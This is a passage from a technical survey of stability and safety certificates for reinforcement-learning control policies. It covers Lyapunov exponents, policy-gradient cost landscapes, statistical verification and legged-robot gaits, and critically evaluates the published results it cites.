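where the second trajectory x̂ starts in the direction that grows fastest. In the clipped example x⁺ = 1.2x + u, trajectories that converge to zero eventually halve their separation at every step, so λ₁ = ln 0.5 = −0.69. A short measurement can give the wrong sign. Near x = 4.9 the separation grows by 20 per cent a step for the first 20 steps, and anyone who stopped there would report +0.18.

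A system with n state variables has n exponents. Their sum is the rate at which a small volume of states grows or shrinks. For a linear closed loop, the exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalues' moduli. For example, the loop that sends (a, b) to (2b, 0.3a) has two exponents of about −0.26, with a sum of about −0.51, although a single step can double the distance between two states.

Young and Pugeault estimated all the Lyapunov exponents in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using a method that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980.

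1. For each state variable, make a copy of the starting state and move it by 10⁻⁴ in that variable.
2. Simulate the original and all the copies for 10 steps and record how much each separation has grown.
3. Make the separations perpendicular to one another again and reset their lengths to 10⁻⁴.
4. Repeat this 100 times and average the logarithms of the growth.

Without the perpendicular step, every copy would drift towards the fastest-growing direction and the method would yield only λ₁. The reset is needed because the separation would otherwise stop growing once it was as large as the region the states move in. Over 1,000 steps in a region of size 1, the estimate without resets could not exceed ln(10⁴)/1,000, or about 0.009, however chaotic the system was.

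### Why a positive exponent is not failure

In the system x⁺ = 2x + u, suppose the motor can only push with full force, so u is 1 or −1. A policy that always pushes against the state gives x⁺ = 2x − 1 for positive x and 2x + 1 for negative x. Every state between −1 and 1 stays in that range forever. The separation between two nearby states on the same side of zero doubles at each step, so λ₁ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. States that start 10⁻⁴ apart are typically about 0.8 apart after 13 steps. If the reward is 1 whenever |x| is at most 1, this policy earns the maximum.

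A system is chaotic when its trajectories separate exponentially but remain in a bounded set, as they do here. Prediction fails after a few multiples of the Lyapunov time, 1/λ₁. Long-run statistics can still be stable, as Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) point out in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*. In the example, the time average of x² tends to 1/3 from almost every starting state.

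If the closed loop is smooth, a positive exponent rules out convergence to an asymptotically stable equilibrium from that starting state. It may still be possible to prove that the state stays within bounds, and for this example the proof takes one line. Such a proof doesn't require predicting where within the bounds the state will be, so Young and Pugeault go too far when they argue that chaos makes it impossible to guarantee safe and reliable behaviour.

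A negative exponent doesn't guarantee convergence to the target either. With the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 1, all trajectories converge to 2 instead of the target, 0.

Young and Pugeault call a system stable if λ₁ is negative, chaotic if λ₁ is positive and the sum of exponents is negative, and unstable if λ₁ and the sum are both positive. These signs don't determine whether the motion is bounded. The system that sends (a, b) to (1.2a, 0.5b) counts as chaotic under this rule, although a grows without limit. Under the full-force policy above, the state never leaves the interval, but the system counts as unstable.

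The exponent also depends on whether the policy can react to the disturbance. The closed-loop exponent is computed with the policy reacting, while the open-loop exponent is computed by replaying the recorded actions and so measures how sensitive the plant would be without feedback. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7x, the closed-loop exponent is −0.69 and the open-loop exponent is ln 1.2, or 0.18. Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, used the sum of the positive open-loop exponents as the only reward when training with PPO. The simulated pendulums, including a triple one, swung up and stayed upright, with an average height of at least 0.98 over ten seeds, on a scale from 0 (hanging) to 1 (fully upright). Without feedback, small errors grow fastest in the upright position, so a large open-loop exponent there indicates that the position is difficult to hold, and a policy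 that holds it may be very good.

### Exponents of trained policies

Young and Pugeault measured closed-loop exponents for policies trained by three algorithms on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems. The algorithms were SAC, TD3 (a related off-policy method) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the plant and trains its policy on trajectories the model predicts. They trained each algorithm three times per task and measured every policy from 20 starting states over 1,000 steps.

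On the three simple tasks (moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up), SAC and TD3 had negative largest exponents. Dreamer V3 had slightly positive largest exponents, but the sum of its exponents was negative. On the four harder tasks, in which a two-legged walker stands, walks or runs and a cheetah-like robot runs, all three algorithms had positive largest exponents and negative sums. With no control, the largest exponent was zero on every task, so the policies created the sensitivity.

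For the walker and the cheetah, zero is also the lowest exponent to expect, because their state includes horizontal position. If the floor is flat and the policy ignores that position, a robot that starts a millimetre further along stays a millimetre further along, however regular its gait. Dreamer V3's exponents on these tasks were well above zero, from 0.03 to 0.17.

Young and Pugeault also measured an exponent for the reward, the rate at which the rewards of neighbouring trajectories separate. On the simple tasks this exponent was negative even for Dreamer V3, so its trajectories separated without lasting differences in reward. On the walker and cheetah tasks it was positive. In one test, changing the torso angle of a walker controlled by SAC by 0.0005 degrees visibly changed its motion after about 50 steps and substantially changed its total reward. A policy with a high average score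 can therefore do much worse from some starting states.

To reduce the exponents, they added a penalty to Dreamer V3's policy loss. From each state, the learned model generates three random predictions of the future, and the penalty is the variance among them. The table gives the average results.

| Task | Reward | Reward with penalty | λ₁ | λ₁ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
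| Cartpole, balancing | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Cartpole, swing-up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, standing | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walking | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, running | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah, running | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

The exponent became negative only on the point mass, and it rose on cartpole swing-up. On the walking task it fell from 0.161 to 0.141, which is a small change in practice, since a separation of 10⁻⁴ takes 66 steps to reach 1 instead of 57.

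Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation. The penalty improved the reward on four of six tasks and made little difference on the other two, standing and cheetah running. But the exponent had risen on swing-up, one of the four, and had fallen more on standing than on any other walker or cheetah task. These two tasks cast doubt on whether the penalty helps with noise by lowering the exponent.

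### Later measurements

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) repeated the measurements in a newer simulator. They also changed the estimator, multiplying the derivatives of the closed loop along a trajectory instead of simulating perturbed copies. They used SAC and PPO on the walker and a humanoid, with three seeds and 100 starting states. The largest exponent was again positive in every case. This supports the measurement method, but it is not an independent replication because the same two researchers did both studies.

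GIFT, the paper's main subject, is a method for lowering the exponent of a policy that has already been trained. It runs the policy from 128 starting states and keeps the trajectory with the highest reward as a reference. It then continues training with a new reward in place of the original. The new reward is highest when the next observation matches the one that follows the nearest point of the reference. Each cell below gives the total reward on the original task, followed by λ₁.

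| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 976; 0.066 | 974; 0.005 | 961; 0.046 | 904; 0.053 |
| Walker, running | 759; 0.084 | 735; 0.011 | 656; 0.107 | 635; 0.064 |
| Humanoid, standing | 937; 0.065 | 962; 0.006 | 84; 0.012 | 13; 0.004 |
| Humanoid, walking | 920; 0.192 | 940; 0.003 | 28; 0.012 | 4; 0.005 |
| Humanoid, running | 282; 0.206 | 346; 0.004 | 12; 0.010 | 8; 0.006 |

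For SAC, GIFT cut the exponent by a factor of 8 to 56 and changed the reward little. The one exception was a gain on humanoid running, which is within the spread across seeds. In the paper's PPO results, the exponent fell by a factor of about three at best and rose on walking, although the paper claims a tenfold reduction for PPO as well.

The exponent needs to be read alongside the reward, because a policy that fails its task can still have a low exponent. PPO had much lower exponents than SAC on all three humanoid tasks but failed all three. A humanoid lying motionless on the floor would also have a low exponent. GIFT lowered PPO's exponents further, while the rewards fell closer to zero.

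Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos to rewards that constrain only part of the state. The reward for humanoid walking depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, but does not constrain the limbs. GIFT's success with SAC fits this explanation. Young and Pugeault's stronger claim, that trajectories converge only if the reward constrains every dimension, does not hold in general. A reward that does not depend on a cart's velocity can still produce a stabilising policy, because the cart cannot stay at the target while it is moving.

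Not all trained policies have positive exponents. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied networks with memory that solve mazes and simple video games. Trained networks settled into repeating cycles and had mostly negative exponents over 1,000 steps, while untrained ones had positive exponents. This does not contradict the walker results, because these tasks return the environment to its start after every episode, which helps to erase differences. Legged gaits can also be partly regular. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a policy for a similar cheetah robot cycles through phases, but in some of them it switches behaviour depending on the state. Nearly identical states on either side of such a switch could lead to different behaviour.

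### The cost of a linear policy

Training changes the policy's parameters, and the return (the total reward or cost) can be as sensitive to those as to the state. Take x⁺ = 2x + u with u = −kx, an undiscounted cost of x² + u² and a start at x = 1. The state after t steps is (2 − k)ᵗ, so the total cost is

J(k) = (1 + k²)/(1 − (2 − k)²) for k between 1 and 3,

and infinite for any other k. The minimum is 4.24, at k = 1.618. At k = 1.01, just inside the stable range, the cost is 101.5.

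The steep rise in cost at the edges of the stable range protects stability during training. From k = 1.01, only values of k between 1.01 and 2.95 have a cost no higher than the current policy's, so updates that never raise the cost never leave the stable range. Gradient descent never raises the cost if its steps are small enough, but large steps can jump out of the stable range. At k = 1.01, the slope of J is about −10,000. A step size of 0.0001 moves k to 2.01, where the cost is 5.04, while a step size of 0.0002 moves it to 3.01, where the closed loop is unstable. Near the optimum, step sizes up to 0.16 work.

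Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that gradient descent finds the optimal policy for linear plants of any dimension, if it starts from a stabilising policy and takes small enough steps. The result is not obvious, because the set of stabilising policies need not be convex. For example, the controllers that send (a, b) to (2b, 0) and to (0, 2a) are both stable, but their average sends it to (b, a), so the state never shrinks. The proof instead uses gradient domination, meaning that the excess cost is at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal policy.

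The permitted step size shrinks as the cost of the initial policy grows, as in the scalar example. The published step size for the natural gradient, a variant that divides the gradient by a measure of how large the states are, is twice as large as the proof allows. Starting from k = 1.01, this step size makes k alternate indefinitely between 1.01 and 2.95, with a cost of 101.5 at both values. Half that step size gives k = 1.98 and a cost of 4.92 after one update.

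Without a model, Fazel and colleagues estimate the gradient by simulating randomly perturbed policies. The perturbations must be small, because changing k from 1.01 to 0.99 destabilises the plant.

In *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems*, Manna, Naha and Adib Yaghmaie (2025) add a penalty for deviating from an expert's actions. They prove that every intermediate policy stabilises a linear plant if the gradients are exact and the step size meets two conditions. One condition keeps each update shorter than the distance from the initial set of acceptable policies to the edge of a larger safe region. The proof also assumes that this larger region is convex, which they acknowledge does not follow from the shape of the cost.

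Deep reinforcement learning usually lacks this barrier. With discounting, the cost becomes infinite only somewhat beyond the stable range. Fixed-length episodes and capped rewards remove the barrier entirely. In the Control Suite tasks, the reward is at most 1 per step for 1,000 steps, so an unstable policy gets a low score rather than an infinite cost, and nothing prevents an update from making a policy unstable.

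### When the return becomes fractal

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) relates the smoothness of the return to the Lyapunov exponent for nonlinear plants with bounded states. If two trajectories start a distance δ apart and separate at the rate λ, their costs at step t differ by at most a multiple of δe^(λt), and discounting multiplies this bound by γᵗ.

If λ is below −ln γ, these differences shrink from step to step and add up to a multiple of δ. The return is then Lipschitz. If λ is above −ln γ, they grow until the separation is as large as the region, which takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. After that the two costs may be unrelated, but the discount has fallen to

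γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α, with α = −ln γ/λ.

The difference in return is therefore at most a constant multiple of δ^α, where α is the Hölder exponent. If α is below 1, the return may be too rough to have a gradient. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for small changes in the policy's parameters.

With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01. An exponent of λ = 0.05 gives an α of about 0.2, so reducing the possible change in return by a factor of 10 can require reducing the parameter change by a factor of 100,000. Without the penalty, all of Dreamer V3's exponents exceed the threshold. After GIFT, SAC's exponents are below it on every task except walker running.

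The theorem limits how rough the return can be but does not prove that it is rough. For example, a constant cost gives a smooth return whatever the dynamics. Wang and colleagues use a non-chaotic system to show that the bound can be tight. Its return is rough only at one point, an unstable equilibrium.

The full-force policy for x⁺ = 2x + u gives a stronger example. With a cost of 1 − cos(πx), the discounted total from x is, apart from a smooth part,

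γ cos(2πx) + γ² cos(4πx) + γ³ cos(8πx) + …

This is a version of Karl Weierstrass's function. In 1916, G. H. Hardy proved that it has no derivative at any point when γ is at least 1/2. The theorem's threshold is also γ = 1/2, because λ is ln 2 here.

Wang and colleagues tested neural network policies with random weights. They perturbed the weights by different amounts and measured how quickly the variance of the return shrank as the perturbations got smaller. For a pendulum, the result was consistent with a smooth return. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43 with γ = 0.9, and the plotted return became more jagged as γ increased. A one-legged hopper showed the same trend.

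None of these computed returns can strictly be fractal, because each is a sum of 1,000 terms, and Wang and colleagues note that a finite sum is smooth if the dynamics are. However, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.05, the derivative after 1,000 steps can be about 10¹⁷, which is no more useful for gradient descent than having no derivative.

Training often succeeds on chaotic tasks anyway, and random exploration is a likely reason. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that a randomised policy smooths the objective, but that more smoothing moves it further from the original problem. The smoothness result of Rudd-Jones and colleagues also requires noise in the plant, the observations or the actions, and it can fail for a fully deterministic chaotic system. The smoothed return describes the policy with its exploration noise, but certificates usually concern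 the deterministic policy without that noise, and its return may still be rough.

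## Certificates when the dynamics are known only from data

The proofs so far use the plant's equations, but engineers often have only recordings of how the plant moves. They can fit a model to the recordings and prove stability for the model. The proof holds for the real plant only if the Lyapunov function V falls on the model by more than the model's error could raise it. If nobody can bound that error, random testing can still give a statistical limit on how often V fails to fall.

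### How model error uses up the decrease

Suppose that the true next state F(x) always lies within ε of the model's prediction F̂(x), and that V has Lipschitz constant K. Then

V(F(x)) ≤ V(F̂(x)) + Kε,

so V falls on the real plant wherever it falls by more than Kε on the model.

In the clipped example between −1 and 1, let the model be x⁺ = 0.5x and V = x². Then K = 2, and V falls by 0.75x² per step on the model. With ε = 0.01, this decrease must exceed Kε = 0.02, so |x| must be above 0.163. The proof therefore shows at best that the state ends up within 0.163 of the target.

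Much of this loss comes from using a single K for the whole interval. A direct calculation gives |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.01, which is less than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.02. No method can improve on 0.02, because the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.01 also satisfies the error bound and converges to 0.02. Proving convergence to the target requires an error bound that shrinks to zero at the target. If the prediction error is at most c|x|, then |x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + c)|x|, and the state converges to the target for any c below 0.5.

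Far from the target, model error shrinks the certified region. Without control, the clipped plant's state grows by 20 per cent a step, and its region of attraction extends to 5. The region would extend only to 3.33 if the growth rate were 30 per cent, and to 10 if it were 10 per cent. Someone who knows only that the rate is between 10 and 30 per cent can certify starting states up to 3.33. Control theorists call a certificate robust if it covers every plant in such a set.

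### A safe region that grows with the data

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) used an error bound that varies from state to state. They modelled the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with a standard deviation σ that is small near recorded data and larger elsewhere. The error bound is βσ, with the factor β chosen so that, with high probability, the true next state is within βσ of the prediction for all states and actions at once. V then has to fall on the model by more than Kβσ plus a margin for the gaps between grid points.

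The algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe in a small region. It certifies the largest sublevel set in which V falls by enough. Among the actions that keep the state in that set, it then tries those with the most uncertain outcomes. The new data reduce σ, so the next certified set can be larger. Berkenkamp and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated pendulum with a neural network policy.

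The clipped example shows how the certified region grows. Suppose the data cover |x| ≤ 2, the model is exact there, and the error bound rises by 0.3 for each unit beyond. For x above 2, the next state is at most 1.2x − 1 + 0.3(x − 2), which is less than x up to x = 3.2. If experiments can then start anywhere in the certified region, the data extend to 3.2, and the same calculation extends the region to 3.92. Another round of experiments extends it to 4.35. With further rounds the boundary approaches 5, the true edge of the region of attraction, and no experiment leaves that region.

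The confidence bounds hold if the unknown dynamics are smooth, meaning that their norm in a function space chosen by the designer does not exceed a given number. The designer can learn from data that this number is too small, but cannot confirm that it is large enough, because a narrow bump in the dynamics between two recorded states would have a large norm and not appear in the data.

### Bounds from Lipschitz constants

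A learned neural model does not come with a σ. Its error can be bounded if both the plant and the model have known Lipschitz constants, L_f and L_m. Suppose that the model's error is at most α at every recorded point, and that every point of the region is within τ of a recorded one. Moving to the nearest recorded point changes the true next state by at most L_f τ and the prediction by at most L_m τ, so the error anywhere is at most

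α + (L_f + L_m)τ.

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, 2022) uses Lipschitz-based bounds. According to *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026), these bounds connect the learned neural model to a satisfiability solver's proof. The method therefore extends the joint training of a policy and a Lyapunov function to plants with unknown dynamics.

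In the clipped example, both constants are 0.5 between −1 and 1. A hundred evenly spaced samples give τ = 0.01, so even a model that fits every sample perfectly may be wrong by 0.01 between samples. The first calculation assumed an error of this size and left everything within 0.163 of the target unproved. In six dimensions, this spacing takes 10¹² points, as in the grid argument, but each point is now an experiment on the plant instead of a calculation.

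Three of the four quantities in the bound can be checked. The errors at the samples and the distances between samples come directly from the data, and methods such as LipSDP bound L_m. For the fourth, the plant's constant L_f, recorded data give only a lower bound. The proof needs an upper bound, which has to come from physical knowledge of the machine.

### Fitting the coefficients of known terms

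Hu and colleagues need far fewer samples because they assume much more. They write the plant as

ẋ = A Z(x, u),

where Z is a known list of functions and only the matrix A is unknown. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, the velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. With exact measurements, least squares recovers A as soon as the recorded values of these functions are linearly independent. Two of the three examples in the paper, a chaotic Lorenz system and a magnetically levitated ball, use exact data. There the fitted model is the plant itself, so the rest of the problem is the same as with known equations.

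The third example is a pendulum, with errors of up to 0.01 in each component of the measured ẋ. These errors make the estimate Â differ from A, and the proof has to cover every matrix consistent with the data. Let a be the length of V's gradient after scaling by the noise bound. Let b be the length of the vector that multiplies the unknown noise when the fitted model predicts ẋ at the current state. The noise can then raise V̇ by at most ab, and Hu and colleagues require

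2∇V·ÂZ + αa² + b²/α < 0,

where α is a positive number that they train together with the networks. Since αa² + b²/α is never less than 2ab, this inequality implies that V falls on the real plant. It is tightest at states where α = b/a, and at other states it asks for more decrease than necessary.

Both a and b shrink in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium, because every function in the pendulum's list is zero there. The term ab therefore shrinks as fast as the decrease in V typically does, which makes a proof of asymptotic stability possible. This would not hold if the position of the equilibrium were also uncertain.

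Hu and colleagues used 50 samples and networks with one layer of 50 units. They used the solver dReal to prove the robust condition for angles within 3.14 radians and velocities within 2 radians per second, except in a small ball around the upright position. The motor's torque was unlimited, so this was not a swing-up task.

Inside the ball they use a quadratic Lyapunov function, which decreases as long as the second derivatives of the closed loop are small enough. They estimate the largest second derivative from sampled states, which can only underestimate the true maximum. The conclusion would still hold if the true maximum were four times the estimate for the pendulum, but only about 1.5 times for the levitated ball. They also sample only inside the ball, although the argument needs the bound on an ellipsoid that extends beyond the ball. Interval arithmetic over a slightly larger ball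 could close both gaps, but the published local argument is not a complete proof.

The proof rests on three assumptions about the data.

- The recorded values of the functions are linearly independent, which is easy to check.
- The noise stays within the stated bound. Large differences between the data and the fitted model would refute this, but small ones do not confirm it.
- The list contains every term in the true dynamics. Extra terms do no harm, but a missing one means that no choice of A describes the plant. If friction from a worn bearing acts only at speeds outside the recorded range, the data cannot reveal it.

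More data do not tighten this kind of bound, because it has to cover the case where all the errors push the estimate in the same direction. For example, if a single coefficient is estimated by averaging T measurements at x = 1, each with an error of up to 0.01, the worst-case error of the average is 0.01 for any T. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, the typical error would shrink like 1/√T, but the guarantee would then hold only with some probability. Hu and colleagues report that their bound becomes harder to satisfy as the number of samples T grows, because they allow the total noise to grow with √T, but that they could still certify the pendulum with 1,000 samples. Most of the growth in noise should cancel, since a fit to more samples is also less sensitive to each error.

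### What a clean test shows

A statistical certificate can be obtained without bounding the model's error, by drawing N states independently at random and checking whether V falls at each one. If V fails to fall on a share p of the states, the probability that all N samples miss that share is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−pN), which is about 5 per cent when pN = 3. So after N samples without a violation, the violating share is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 samples the limit is 0.0003, which is also the strongest bound that the clean pendulum test of Long and colleagues could establish.

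The rule does not depend on the number of state variables, and it needs only the ability to run the plant or a simulator from the chosen states. It does require fresh samples. If the algorithm fitted V to the same states, a clean result is less surprising, and the bound has to account for the number of fitted parameters. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use the sample size

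N = 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε

for d fitted parameters, a violating share of at most ε and a confidence of 1 − δ. With seven parameters and 95 per cent confidence, this gives a limit of 20/N instead of 3/N. The formula applies to convex problems, so they refit only the last layer of the network. This refitting was necessary, because in every test the network from ordinary training violated a condition at one or more samples.

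Kong and colleagues study certificates for reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, in random plants with known equations. For a five-dimensional plant, a proof that covers every state took 32 hours, while the statistical version with a million samples took 31 seconds on a different computer. The statistical version also worked in ten dimensions, but Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing inside the violating set.

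That set may be small and still matter to every trajectory. Suppose that the test states are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the equilibrium. A smaller ball with the same center that contains a share of 0.0003 of the volume has radius 0.017 in two dimensions, 0.26 in six and 0.51 in twelve. Every trajectory that converges has to enter this smaller ball, and V could fail to decrease there.

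A violating set can also stop trajectories from moving further inwards. In the plane, a ring at radius 0.5 with a width of 0.0003 has the same share. If the motion points outwards in the ring and inwards everywhere else, every trajectory that starts outside the ring stops there. A modest Lipschitz constant for the plant would rule out such a thin ring, but not the inner ball.

### Sampling whole trajectories

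Boffi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by sampling trajectories instead of states. They count a trajectory as a violation if V does not fall fast enough at any point along it, so a ring that every trajectory crosses would show up in every sample. The method learns V from recorded trajectories, without a model of the plant. With n trajectories and k parameters in V, the share of starting states that lead to a violation is at most about k/n, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on V and the plant.

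They then turn this share into a statement about individual states. A violating set with a small share cannot contain a large ball, so every starting state well inside the region has a non-violating one within some small distance r. If trajectories that start close together stay close together, V must also fall along the trajectory from the original state, up to an error that depends on r. Like the margin Kε, this error does not shrink near the equilibrium, so the theorem excludes a ball around it. Halving the ball's radius takes 2²ᵖ times as many trajectories for p state variables, or 4,096 times as many for six. Boffi and colleagues note that this exponential growth in p is unavoidable without further assumptions about the plant.

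Incremental stability, the assumption that nearby trajectories stay close, is stronger than Lyapunov's definition of stability, and finite data cannot establish it. The theorem shows how good a learned V is for a plant that already satisfies this assumption, so it cannot be the first evidence that a new policy is stable.

Boffi and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated four-legged robot. A random push knocks the robot off balance, and a hand-tuned controller, not a learned policy, returns it to standing. They trained V on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 more. In the median of 30 trials, the upper limit on the share of trajectories where V fails was 1.11 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Without any failures in the test, the limit would have been below 0.05 per cent, so V must have failed on about 80 of the test trajectories, although the robot may still have recovered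 on those.

### Estimating the worst case

Another statistical approach estimates the largest value of V̇ in a region instead of the share of violations. If the largest value is negative, V falls everywhere in the region. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) does this for plants with known equations.

1. Start many random searches in the region, each of which moves uphill on V̇ with some added noise.
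2. Divide the searches into blocks and keep the largest final value of V̇ from each block.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. This is the family of distributions that the largest of many independent samples approaches, and in this case it has a finite upper end.
4. Refit the distribution to resampled data to get an upper confidence limit for that end. Accept the region if the limit is negative and the distribution fits the maxima well.

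The confidence level is valid only if the searches have run long enough to explore the whole region in the right proportions. Zanotta and colleagues say that finite runs cannot generally establish this, and call the result a conditional certificate. If every search misses a narrow peak where V̇ is positive, the distribution can fit the data well and still have the wrong upper end.

The statistical method was tested on a two-dimensional oscillator with a known region of attraction, using a Lyapunov function V from sum-of-squares programming. An exact proof with this V covered 95 per cent of the region. The statistical method accepted 83 per cent, so it was conservative here. With a simpler V designed for the study, it accepted 37 per cent.

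They also measured how many state variables each method could handle within ten minutes.

| Method | Largest dimension |
|---|---|
| Network trained on Zubov's equation, satisfiability solver | 2 |
| Input-convex network, satisfiability solver | 2 |
| Simpler neural Lyapunov function, satisfiability solver | 10 |
| Sum-of-squares programming | 20 |
| SCORE | 500 |

The plant in this comparison is linear, ẋ = Mx, so the eigenvalues of M determine its stability exactly. A computer finds them for a 500 × 500 matrix in about a second. The test shows that the searches and the fit remain fast in 500 dimensions, but it gives no evidence about nonlinear plants of that size. The methods also used different Lyapunov functions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the verifier.

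As the dimension N grows, the estimate of the distribution's upper end also becomes very sensitive to small errors in the fit. By the theorem in the paper, the distribution's shape parameter is −2/N for an ordinary smooth peak in N dimensions, or −0.004 for N = 500. The formula for the upper end divides the distribution's width by this number, which puts the end 250 widths above the typical maximum. If the fit gives −0.008 instead, the distance halves to 125 widths.

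### Statistically verified policies on real machines

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built random testing into training and then tried the resulting policies in flight and driving tests. They start with an ellipsoid of states that a linear controller can handle according to a linear model. They then train a policy network on sampled starting states using an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the network's weights and favours those that score well. Random tests in simulation supply counterexamples for further training. Once a policy passes the tests, the algorithm enlarges the ellipsoid.

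A run fails if it breaks a limit on position, angle, speed or another state variable, or if its total reward is too low. The final guarantee is that at most 1 per cent of random runs fail, with 99 per cent confidence. By the calculation above, this takes about 460 runs with no failures. The guarantee covers safety and reward over a fixed number of simulated steps, so it does not imply that the state converges.

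The confidence level also applies only to a single check. A policy with a failure rate just above 1 per cent has about a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the loop tests 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. A loop that keeps testing new candidates therefore needs a stricter level for each check to justify the same overall confidence.

The final ellipsoids were 6.14 times as large as the initial ones for the cartpole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If these figures are volumes, as the paper's objective suggests, both correspond to growth in length of about 57 per cent per direction, because the cartpole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. Curcio and colleagues also tested policies trained with SAC. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke a safety limit.

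| Policy | Cartpole, initial region | Cartpole, enlarged | Quadrotor, initial region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy with verification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC, reward shaped by a Lyapunov function | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC, adaptive penalty for unsafe states | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

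All the SAC policies had converged to similar average returns, so their learning curves did not reveal these failures. The comparison does not show that evolution strategies are better in general, because the verified policies trained on their own failures and used up to 1,000 processor cores for 14 to 32 hours on the quadrotor, whereas each SAC policy trained on one core for about 10 hours.

Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller with two verified policies on the physical machines. One of the policies had trained with noise in its observations and actions. They released the cart from three positions, with and without a strong fan blowing on it. The noise-trained policy settled in 58 to 86 steps, or less than two seconds. The other verified policy took between 699 steps and the full 1,000, about as long as the linear controller in most cases. When the cart started farthest from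 the target with the fan on, this policy took the full 1,000 steps, while the linear controller settled in 118. Both policies had passed the same statistical check, so the difference between them came from the training noise, not the certificate.

The quadrotor flew between waypoints in an indoor cage. With the fan on, the linear controller failed, but both verified policies completed the course. The noise-trained policy followed the course more accurately but more slowly than the other verified policy.

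Curcio and colleagues also tested policies from the first stage of training, which had passed the same check on the initial, smaller region. On the real cartpole, the policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the pole. In a more detailed quadrotor simulator, neither first-stage policy completed the course, and the policy trained with noise crashed. A policy can pass the check in one simulator and fail in another because the 1 per cent limit applies only to the simulator and starting states that produced the samples.

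They conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware and can be used to measure readiness. The final policies did transfer better, but they had also trained for longer and on harder starting states, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a larger region from that of the extra training. There were also too few hardware tests to provide a statistical guarantee on their own. The cartpole tests covered six conditions per policy, and even six successes in six independent runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent.

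## Walking robots and other policies that certificates do not yet cover

The largest closed loop in the formal verification experiments above had eight state variables. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged research robot, has 36: twelve joint angles, six numbers for the position and orientation of its body, and the rate at which each of these changes. A Unitree G1 humanoid with 23 joint motors has 58. Reinforcement learning has become the usual way to make such robots walk, but none of the proofs described so far covers a walking policy.

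Size is one obstacle to certifying these policies. A certificate also requires an equilibrium or orbit that the robot returns to, dynamics regular enough for a proof, and a policy whose action depends only on the modelled state. Someone must then find a suitable function and verify it.

### Walking as a periodic orbit

Apart from its horizontal position, a walking robot's state goes round a closed curve, called a periodic orbit, instead of returning to a resting state. The definitions of stability still apply if distance to the origin is replaced by distance to the curve. An orbit is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near the curve stay near it and converge to it.

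For example, let a point in the plane have distance r from the centre and angle φ, with

ṙ = 1 − r and φ̇ = 1.

The function V = (r − 1)² is zero on the whole unit circle and decreases along trajectories everywhere else nearby, so the circle is asymptotically stable. Two points that start on the circle a quarter turn apart stay a quarter turn apart forever. Similarly, a robot may resume its gait slightly early or late after a push, and a definition of stability that required it to return to its original timing would reject a good gait. *Learning to Move in Rhythm* (2025) builds motion policies from an oscillator of this kind and proves orbital stability with a similar V. The proof is about the differential equation that the policy defines, so the guarantee holds on a robot only if the motors follow that equation.

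Researchers usually compare a legged robot's states once per gait cycle. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) uses the state at which a chosen foot hits the ground, and defines the Poincaré map P as the function from that state to the state at the foot's next impact. A gait is a fixed point of P, and it is locally asymptotically stable if all eigenvalues of P's derivative at that point have modulus below 1.

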